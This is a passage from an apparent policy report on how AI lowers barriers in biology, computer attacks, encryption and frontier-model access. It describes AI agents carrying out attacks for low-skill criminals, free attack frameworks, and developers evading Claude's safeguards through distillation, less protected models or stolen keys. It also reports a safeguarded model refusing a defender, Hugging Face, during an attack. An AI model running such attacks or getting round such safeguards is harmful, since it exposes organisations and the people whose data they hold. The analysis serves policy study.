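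The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many verified clones from the same amount of DNA. A new way of joining the DNA accounted for a factor of 2.6, and a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria accounted for a factor of 36. The joining method used two proteins that OpenAI had not seen used together in a laboratory method before. Many of the other promising ideas did less well when tested again, and OpenAI cautions that the improvements are specific to its set-up.

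The study is evidence that better technique does not come only from hands-on experience. GPT-5 had none, but it suggested the treatment that produced most of the gain, which biologists usually avoid because they consider the bacteria too fragile. However, it found this treatment by proposing 13 variants of the step, which skilled people then carried out and measured. Someone who could not run the experiments reliably would have had no trustworthy results for choosing between the variants.

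OpenAI's partners also built a robot that turns plain-English instructions into laboratory actions. An early version of the improved procedure did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people carried out both, and a similar 2.13 times as well when the robot did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise liquid handling, better temperature control and more of the subtleties of manual technique.

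The two studies suggest that the gap between a digital design and workable instructions has narrowed a great deal, while the gap between instructions and a finished result has narrowed less. People did all the physical work in RAND's experiment and most of it in OpenAI's, where the robot was a specialised system its builders had tuned for this procedure. Both studies used models from 2025, so today's models can probably do more of the design work, but neither study shows how far robots have improved since.

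### Does screening work if some suppliers don't do it?

The main argument for controlling physical steps is that the controls apply whichever AI model someone uses. A model's refusal stops only that model's users, whereas a DNA supplier sees the same order whether the design came from a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Because the supplier checks particular orders instead of general questions about biology, it can leave nearly all legitimate customers alone, which gives the check a high Targetedness Ratio in Anderljung and Hazell's terms.

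Critics reply that screening restricts only the customers of companies that do it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Many governments have never considered the issue. Zakaria and colleagues argue that protection depends on the least strict supplier available.

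The figure of 69 exaggerates the gap because it counts small and large companies equally and leaves out companies that screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Large Chinese suppliers have committed to the industry consortium's standards, although China has no national screening policy. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, and foreign companies that want their business would have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins therefore estimate that US rules could reach about half of all orders. But they assume a law covering the whole American market, and the November policy covers only part of it. NTI points out that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, though no rule requires them to.

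Even if most orders were screened, an attacker could seek out a company that does not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work. The goals are for more than 80% of companies to screen orders and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% of companies screened and that 90% of those would catch a given dangerous order. A buyer who chose a company at random would have a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which companies did not screen could order from them and avoid screening entirely.

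That difference explains why Sentinel also aims for what it calls strategic ambiguity, meaning that policies and public statements should leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting refused orders to the police helps for a similar reason. A buyer who is silently refused can try another supplier without risk, but reporting makes each attempt risky. If each attempt had a 72% chance of detection and attempts were independent, a buyer who made two would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once. Under the new US policy, verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

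The critics are therefore right that partial screening cannot stop a well-informed buyer, but it can still stop careless ones and make others visible. Its value rises steeply as the last few suppliers join, which is a reason to prefer a law covering the whole market to a condition on research grants. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that current screening needs to improve because of advances in biology and AI, and that it may eventually prove less robust than they had hoped. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that even a perfect system would not remove the need for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

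Benchtop synthesizers remove the outside supplier who would otherwise check each order, so the US policy puts the check inside the machine. A new synthesizer must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. This check is a rule implemented in software, like an AI model's refusals. The policy covers only new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones, 王 reports. The EU's proposal would also require synthesizers to include screening.

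Cloud laboratories move control in the opposite direction, because the company that runs them can see every job. They could also let customers do experiments without their own equipment or practical skill. Whether they make misuse easier or harder depends on whether operators check customers and their requests. The US policy regulates purchases of DNA and synthesizers but has no equivalent system for approving laboratory services. Sentinel has started a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies. It also considers benchtop machines essential to its 2030 goals, but Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full-time on the machines' security.

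## What has happened to the skill barrier in computer attacks?

Every biological attack requires a person or machine to handle living material at some point, but most computer attacks have no comparable step. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and the skill to find and exploit a weakness in someone else's system. Skill was long the scarcest of the three. Attackers without it, known as "script kiddies", could only run programs that better programmers had written.

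RAND has measured the skill barrier in computer attacks twice using the same tasks, first with people and then with AI agents. The results are the clearest before-and-after comparison available for any harm pathway.

### RAND's trial and retest

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that the UK's AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, some of them novices and others with a technical background. Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

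The tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, a standard security exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Each of the three challenges covered a complete attack, and participants had eight hours to work on them.

AI made little measurable difference. The share of novices who finished the easiest challenge was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and the gain for technical participants was 5 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. In a trial with, say, 39 novices in each group and a 30% success rate without AI, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 18 points about one time in ten.

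Novices gained most on the opening questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at every later step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. Half of the people with AI were also slowed down by refusals, so the results partly reflect the rules placed on the AI as well as its ability to help.

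In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. They used two models that were publicly available in April 2026.

| | Trial with people | Retest with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chatbots from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who did the work | The participant, with or without advice from AI | The agent, with a person stepping in when a process got stuck |
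| Time | Up to eight hours | Less than an hour per challenge |
| Easiest challenge | Novices gained 18 points from AI, technical participants 5 | Solved |
| Harder challenges | Nearly everyone failed | Solved |
| Cost of the AI | Not reported | Less than $20 for all the challenges together |

In the trial, AI gave advice. The participant had to understand it, try it, read the result, explain it to the chatbot and notice when the advice was wrong. A novice could make a mistake at any of these steps. In the retest, the agent did all of this itself, and people's instructions to it contained no meaningful security knowledge.

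As with a laboratory protocol, modest gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance that a long attack succeeds. If a challenge has 20 independent steps, someone who gets each one right 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of finishing, while someone who gets each one right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance. Agents can also retry a failed step within seconds, which raises their chance of finishing further.

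The retest changed both the models and the way they were used, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. But the agents finished in less than an eighth of the time allowed to people, so neither problem is likely to explain the result. For anyone who can install the software, skill is no longer a barrier to attacking an unguarded practice system with a known weakness.

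This happened quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, still described fully autonomous attacks as limited, noting that agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. AISI measures the length of the security tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that projection too.

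Human skill still matters in computer attacks that use AI. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges, 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted at least one challenge. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5% of teams. The best human team beat the best AI team, and every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial, but the results are consistent with RAND's finding that novices may gain more from AI than technical people do.

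### From preparation to live attacks

The closest real-world counterpart to the retest is a case that OALABS, a security research group, reconstructed from more than 1,000 AI agent sessions left on a server. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave the agents only vague instructions and let them work out the rest. The attacker completed whole attacks with little skill, and no biological study has found anyone doing the equivalent.

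Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

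Skill was a poor guide to risk. A user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of different methods a user tried was an equally weak predictor. The highest-scoring user, a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system in which AI linked the stages of an attack and carried them out.

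Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they left out banned accounts for which they lacked detail. Because the score includes the AI's contribution, it will rise as people hand more work to AI, even if their attacks succeed no more often. The score measures how worrying an account looks, and Guru and colleagues say that it does not predict success.

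During that year, most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used AI to develop attack tools, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of these, by contrast, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, while people chose the targets and reviewed what had been stolen.

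| Attacker | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | At least four websites breached; about 140,000 records taken from a campaign platform | About a month |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked | About four days |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Login credentials covering more than 40 companies, taken through one software supplier | About 34 hours |
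| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Not stated |
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not stated |

Anthropic concludes that campaigns like some of these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is the company's judgement, since nobody can rerun the attacks without AI. It chose the cases because they were notable, and the organisations targeted were not necessarily breached. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude, and every attempt to get it failed.

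Several of these attackers were not novices either. The undergraduates studied computing, one had interned at a security company, and the espionage group was professional. For them, AI replaced a team's labour more than it replaced knowledge. One of the Chinese team's automated research programmes found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, and parts of the operation kept running while its owners were away. The activist's campaign is better evidence about the skill barrier, because Anthropic presents it as the work of a low-level attacker who achieved what used to take an organised group.

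### Free attack frameworks

The espionage group of November 2025 had to build its own system for linking the stages of an attack. Less than a year later, anyone could download such a system in the form of an agent framework, which is software that connects an AI model to other tools and divides a large task among several agents. Security staff use these frameworks for authorised tests of their own systems, but attackers can use them against anyone.

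The FBI issued an alert about one of them on November 13, 2026. According to the reprint in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), people with little technical expertise can use it to run complex attacks on many targets at once, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

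Security companies published similar findings within days of the alert. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, brings several of them together:

- CrowdStrike saw one group use the framework to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days.
- Palo Alto Networks counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations with another free framework between August and September.
- Google found that second framework in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector.
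- Amazon reported that attackers were stealing access to AI models and using it to power further attacks.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has dealt with many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Attacks have become faster and attackers can reach more organisations, but as CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains, the frameworks don't change the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they target.

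An attempt to restrict the first framework by rule has already failed. Its developer removed it from public view in October after reports of misuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. Nobody can recall the copies, as with an open-weight model. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 installations on the open internet.

It is much less clear how common these attacks are. CISA would not tell reporters how many federal agencies had been affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a wider shift towards largely automated attacks, but it named no victims and gave no count. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, as *FBI issues new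 warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains.) Many of the other figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

In November an unknown group infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI, through a service the sites shared. Criminals could already reach many victims at once when those victims shared a weakness. AI agents make it easier to attack many organisations whose systems differ.

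### What does an attack cost?

In a case from September 2026, a hacker set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and left them to work for several weeks. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the manufacturers Deere and Cummins. The AI use cost about $5,000, which Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, puts at roughly $50 per breach.

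Each attempt cost about $4 and about 8% succeeded, so each breach cost about $50. If a skilled person had the same success rate but needed a day for each website, at $200 a day, the same campaign would have cost $240,000, or $2,400 per breach. Attacking a company whose data was worth $1,000 to a thief would lose money at that price but is profitable at $50.

Small organisations used to have some protection because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. Nobody designed that protection, just as nobody designed the expense that once limited police surveillance in the *Jones* case. This built-in barrier came from the labour that attacks required, and it is disappearing even if the organisations' own security is as good as ever.

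The cost of computing power limits very large campaigns, but many individuals can afford $5,000. Some attackers avoid that expense by using stolen access to AI models to run their agents.

### Detection and active defenders

The success rate of 8% against real websites also shows that skill was not the only barrier. Agents solved every challenge in RAND's retest, but every practice system contains a weakness that the player is meant to find, and many real websites may have had none that the agents could use. The difference in success rates is a reason not to treat test scores as forecasts.

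Sperisen and colleagues similarly point out that nobody was monitoring the practice systems in their own tests, so the agents didn't have to avoid detection. The researchers want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond, although such tests are harder to build and their results will depend on how good the defenders are. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an early test of this kind, in which AI agents attacked their opponents' systems while defending identical systems of their own. The defenders also had to keep their services running, as a real hospital or bank must.

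John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks generate a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. He added that a thief may not care, as long as the agents can take something valuable before anyone stops them.

Much then depends on how quickly the defenders respond. If an intrusion takes three hours, a security team that investigates alarms within one hour has a good chance of stopping it, while a team that reads them the next morning has almost none. One of the security executives quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes rural hospitals and water utilities with a handful of computer staff and nobody watching overnight. Two of the executives want the federal government to help pay for shared round-the-clock monitoring. They have a commercial interest in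 such spending, but their account of the shortage fits Hultquist's report that firms that help victims recover are at capacity and turning some cases away.

For these organisations, the shortage of skill is now among defenders. An attacker can add another AI agent for a few dollars, while a utility that wants security staff at night has to find and train them.

Detection tools can also lose their usefulness faster than before. Security software recognises known attack programs, so attackers used to face more work each time one of theirs was detected. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check for detection and rebuild the programs automatically. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". Anthropic still noticed the group's activity, because it could see what the group was asking Claude to do.

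By the sorting test, good security is a built-in barrier, but only while people maintain it. People keep finding new flaws in software, and without staff who follow a policy of fixing those flaws, even a well-secured system would become steadily easier to enter.

### Do defenders gain as much from AI?

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and tests that cover only attacks don't measure this. AISI used frontier models to examine its own cloud systems and found faulty settings. It says this work has materially improved the systems' security. The approaches that took more human effort gave clearer results. The UK government has also completed a pilot in which teams used AI to search public-sector software for weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*.

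Defenders have some lasting advantages. They know their own systems, can inspect software before they release it, and do not have to hide. Once they repair a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whatever model the attacker uses. If AI made finding flaws equally easy for both sides, a careful organisation with enough staff might end up safer than before.

After finding a flaw, defenders must write a repair, check that it does not break anything, and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker can use the flaw the same day. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already attack many systems that lack the latest repairs, or will be able to very soon. AI seems likely to help well-staffed defenders a great deal but do little for neglected systems, which would widen the gap between them.

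Developers are trying to give defenders a head start through rules on access. Guru and colleagues describe automatic blocks on clearly harmful requests to Anthropic's most capable models, and a verification programme for people whose defensive work looks like an attack. Anthropic also studies its strongest model's attack abilities before offering it widely. In its September report, the company found no malicious computer activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have these stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, although it covers only what the company detected.

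Such rules can also obstruct the people they are meant to help. When an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked a model with safeguards for help, and it refused. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as part of its defence. Forlini reports the case as an argument for open-weight models, but it also supports the narrower conclusion that a verification programme helps only defenders who enrol before they are attacked. Attackers can also use open-weight models to avoid refusals, and those models are getting closer to the frontier.

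### Encryption as a resource barrier

Encryption is a built-in barrier. It protects data even from someone who has intercepted it, because reading the data without the key would take more computing power than anyone could obtain, and mathematicians can estimate how much. But attackers often do not need to break encryption. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, which give a thief the same access as their owner.

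RSA, a widely used method, relies on a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone can know the large number, but only someone who knows the primes can work out the private key. For a large number *n*, the best known method on ordinary computers takes roughly this much work to find them:

work ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm and "exp" is its inverse. The formula is approximate, but it shows how fast the work grows with the length of the number in bits (binary digits).

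| Length | Work compared with 829 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | Factored in 2020 |
| 1,024 bits | About 200 times | An older key length |
| 2,048 bits | About 230 billion times | A common minimum today |

AI could weaken this barrier by helping people write faster factoring software for hardware they already have. That might let a large company or a state break 1,024-bit keys, but better programming can't close a gap of 230 billion times.

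A mathematical shortcut would do far more damage. Each extra bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so a shortcut that cut a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, or by a factor of about 18 billion billion. A shortcut would also spread more easily, because anyone who read about it could use it, whereas someone who breaks one RSA key has to start again on the next.

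It is unclear how close anyone has come to finding one. At the end of November, Anthropic published attacks on several encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, reports that nobody could carry out these attacks in practice. Robinson (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency urged organisations to move to newer encryption standards, and that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies backed it in a joint statement. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, went further and told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics behind internet security.

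Prince said he had been briefed on something he could not yet describe, so outsiders cannot check his claim. His company also already provides the newer encryption. Government agencies urged a faster change, but their assessment was calmer. They said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Skinner, 2026, *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare’s Warning Over AI Encryption*).

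Defenders can rebuild this barrier more easily than most. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits takes its owner a little more computing time and multiplies an attacker's work by about a billion. A newly discovered shortcut for breaking the encryption is harder to deal with, because a longer key may not be enough and every organisation that relies on the broken method has to replace it.

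## How long do computing power and data keep the strongest AI in few hands?

Encryption holds because nobody has enough computing power to break it. Computing power also limits who can build a frontier model, but less reliably, because the amount needed for any given ability falls every year. Once a model exists, its developer can give it away, and others can copy part of what it does or steal access to it.

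### Three different costs

"The cost of AI" can mean the cost of training a new frontier model, of matching that model later, or of running a model that someone else has trained. Only the first is clearly rising.

| Cost | Recent figure | Change each year |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run | Rises about 3.5 times |
| Matching its ability later | Depends on how long the follower waits | Computing power needed falls about 10 times, with wide uncertainty |
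| Running a finished model | $10 for roughly 750,000 words of output from one leading open-weight model | Price of a fixed ability falls about 5 to 10 times |

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4's cost in 2023. That means the cost roughly doubled each year. The *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a faster rate, 3.5 times a year. Companies seldom disclose what a run costs, so neither figure is precise.

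The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the cost of development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. In Epoch AI's earlier study of models such as GPT-4, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs and energy for no more than 6%.

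Few companies can keep up with this spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development.

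One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Its trained parameters, or weights, take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, so an ordinary home computer cannot run it (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Holding the weights would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Denain and Wu assume that such a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so renting 18 would cost $27 to $54 an hour.

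Most users would simply pay Moonshot to use the model. The company charges $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That comes to about one cent for 750 words. An OpenAI model from 2023 cost a fifth as much for the same amount of text, but was far less capable.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer training methods work mainly by getting models to produce longer answers, so each advance makes AI more expensive to use. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of any fixed ability falls fast. Both can be true, since a new ability may be expensive at first and cheap later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that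 rate, a task that costs $10,000 to run today would cost $100 in two to three years.

### When can a small group afford to train one?

Suppose that a model costs *C* to train today and that the cost of matching it falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, the cost is *C*/*r*^*t*. A group with a budget *B* can afford to match the model once that figure has fallen to *B*, which happens after:

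*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

To fall from $100 million to $100,000, a cost must shrink by a factor of 1,000. This takes 3 years if the cost falls tenfold each year, and about 6.3 years if it falls threefold each year.

The best measured value of *r* is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. AI chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying the two central figures gives an *r* of about 15.

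| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years from $100 million to $100,000 | Years if chips also keep getting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Other estimates span this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks specifically at how fast followers catch up. Its method gives 16-fold or 60-fold progress per year, depending on how the author averages the data, and he expects about 20-fold for the coming year.

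A much higher starting cost adds only a modest delay. With an *r* of 15, a model that cost $500 million would take about seven months longer to come within reach than one that cost $100 million. But if the cost of new frontier models rises 3.5 times each year, each year's models will take someone with a fixed budget about five and a half months longer to match than the previous year's. A small group could therefore fall further behind the frontier while still gaining abilities that only a few companies once had.

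Besides the uncertainty about *r*, these results are rough because the formula assumes that progress is constant and that small developers benefit from new methods as much as large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the second assumption. In its experiments, the modern design for language models needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design at a small scale, but 26 times less with 30 times as much computing power. If much of the measured progress works like this, a developer with $100,000 will not get the full benefit. These experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales.

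According to Epoch AI, better training data may also account for much of the progress. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, and a small group would have to buy that data, make it or take it from someone else.

Some costs hardly fall. If 1% of the original $100 million was spent on work that never got cheaper, the total could not drop below $1 million, and a group with $100,000 could never afford it. Salaries are the obvious candidate, although a group that follows the leaders needs fewer experts if the leaders have already shown what works.

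### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most people who want a powerful model can download one instead of training it. The useful measure for them is the open-weight lag, which is the time between the first proprietary model with a given ability and the first equally good open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached its score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

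The answer depends on which tests researchers use.

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General ability, average from January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Ability in computer security, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

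The four-month average comes from Epoch AI's general index, and the computer security figure from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 sets of tests and found that the lag was about twice as long when the questions were private, probably because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Measures based on public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are in real use.

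However, all these measures count from the date a proprietary model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag between the best AI in existence and the best AI that anyone can download is probably longer than measured.

A model that people can download may still need many rented chips to run. However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that frontier abilities reached models small enough for a personal computer within about a year. That estimate is more than a year old.

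These lags are shorter than differences in spending would suggest. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai spent about $27 million on final training runs in roughly a year, while OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024. If Z.ai had needed to wait for costs to fall about 18-fold, it would have been about 13 months behind at an *r* of 15, and about eight months behind even at the fastest rate in the table above. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different periods and budgets have grown since, but it suggests that something besides falling costs is helping followers catch up.

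Part of the help is knowledge. Followers can read published research, see which ideas worked and skip many failed experiments. If they do, final training runs should take up a larger share of their computing budgets than of the leaders'. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent about 23% of its budget on these runs, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai spent only 12%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

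### Open release, copying and theft

Releasing a model openly gives away the result of training, the most expensive step. For one stage of training its Beam model, Reflection AI used 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that stage would have cost $28 million. Anyone can now download the model for free and pay only to run it.

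If any developer with a good enough model releases its weights, people who only want to use a model no longer face the cost of training as a barrier. Company policy or law determines whether developers keep their weights private, so for these users the barrier is largely a rule rather than a built-in resource limit.

Open release also ends the developer's safeguards, because the model then runs on other people's machines, where the developer cannot stop anyone from altering it. Barnett classifies releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

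Developers who are behind can also copy abilities from a model whose weights are private. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. According to Epoch AI, one early example kept 97% of a language model's ability with 3% of the computing power used for the original.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. For five of the cases, it gave the number of exchanges, each made up of a request and Claude's answer.

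| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly obtained exchanges through resellers or a service of their own. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

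Even at full price, gaining abilities this way would cost little compared with a frontier training run. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude had contained 2,000 tokens of output at $20 per million tokens, the total would have been about $6 million. The length and price are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the cost of the text sent to Claude.

It is harder to tell how much distillation contributed to the resulting models. A Moonshot representative has said that the improvement in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came mainly from the company's own design innovations. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences. The timing is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have used exchanges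 it had already collected. Anthropic competes with these companies, and although it can count the exchanges, it cannot observe how much they improved the models.

Distillation matters for misuse because the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or computer tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. General reasoning skill apparently carries over from one subject to another. If so, a developer cannot keep hazardous abilities from spreading just by blocking hazardous questions.

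Blocking can still make copying harder. Z.ai tried to copy the computer security skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. One company's safeguards therefore keep an ability from being copied only if other companies with similar models have safeguards too.

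Someone who steals an access key pays nothing to use a model, but this access is more limited because the model still runs on its developer's computers, where safeguards apply and the developer can cancel the key. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, attackers used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stealing the weights would be much worse, because it would have the same effect as an open release. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte and that anyone who has them can copy them like other software.

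### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this time, only a few companies control the capability, and everyone else can prepare for its spread. For instance, defenders can repair software, or suppliers can start screening orders.

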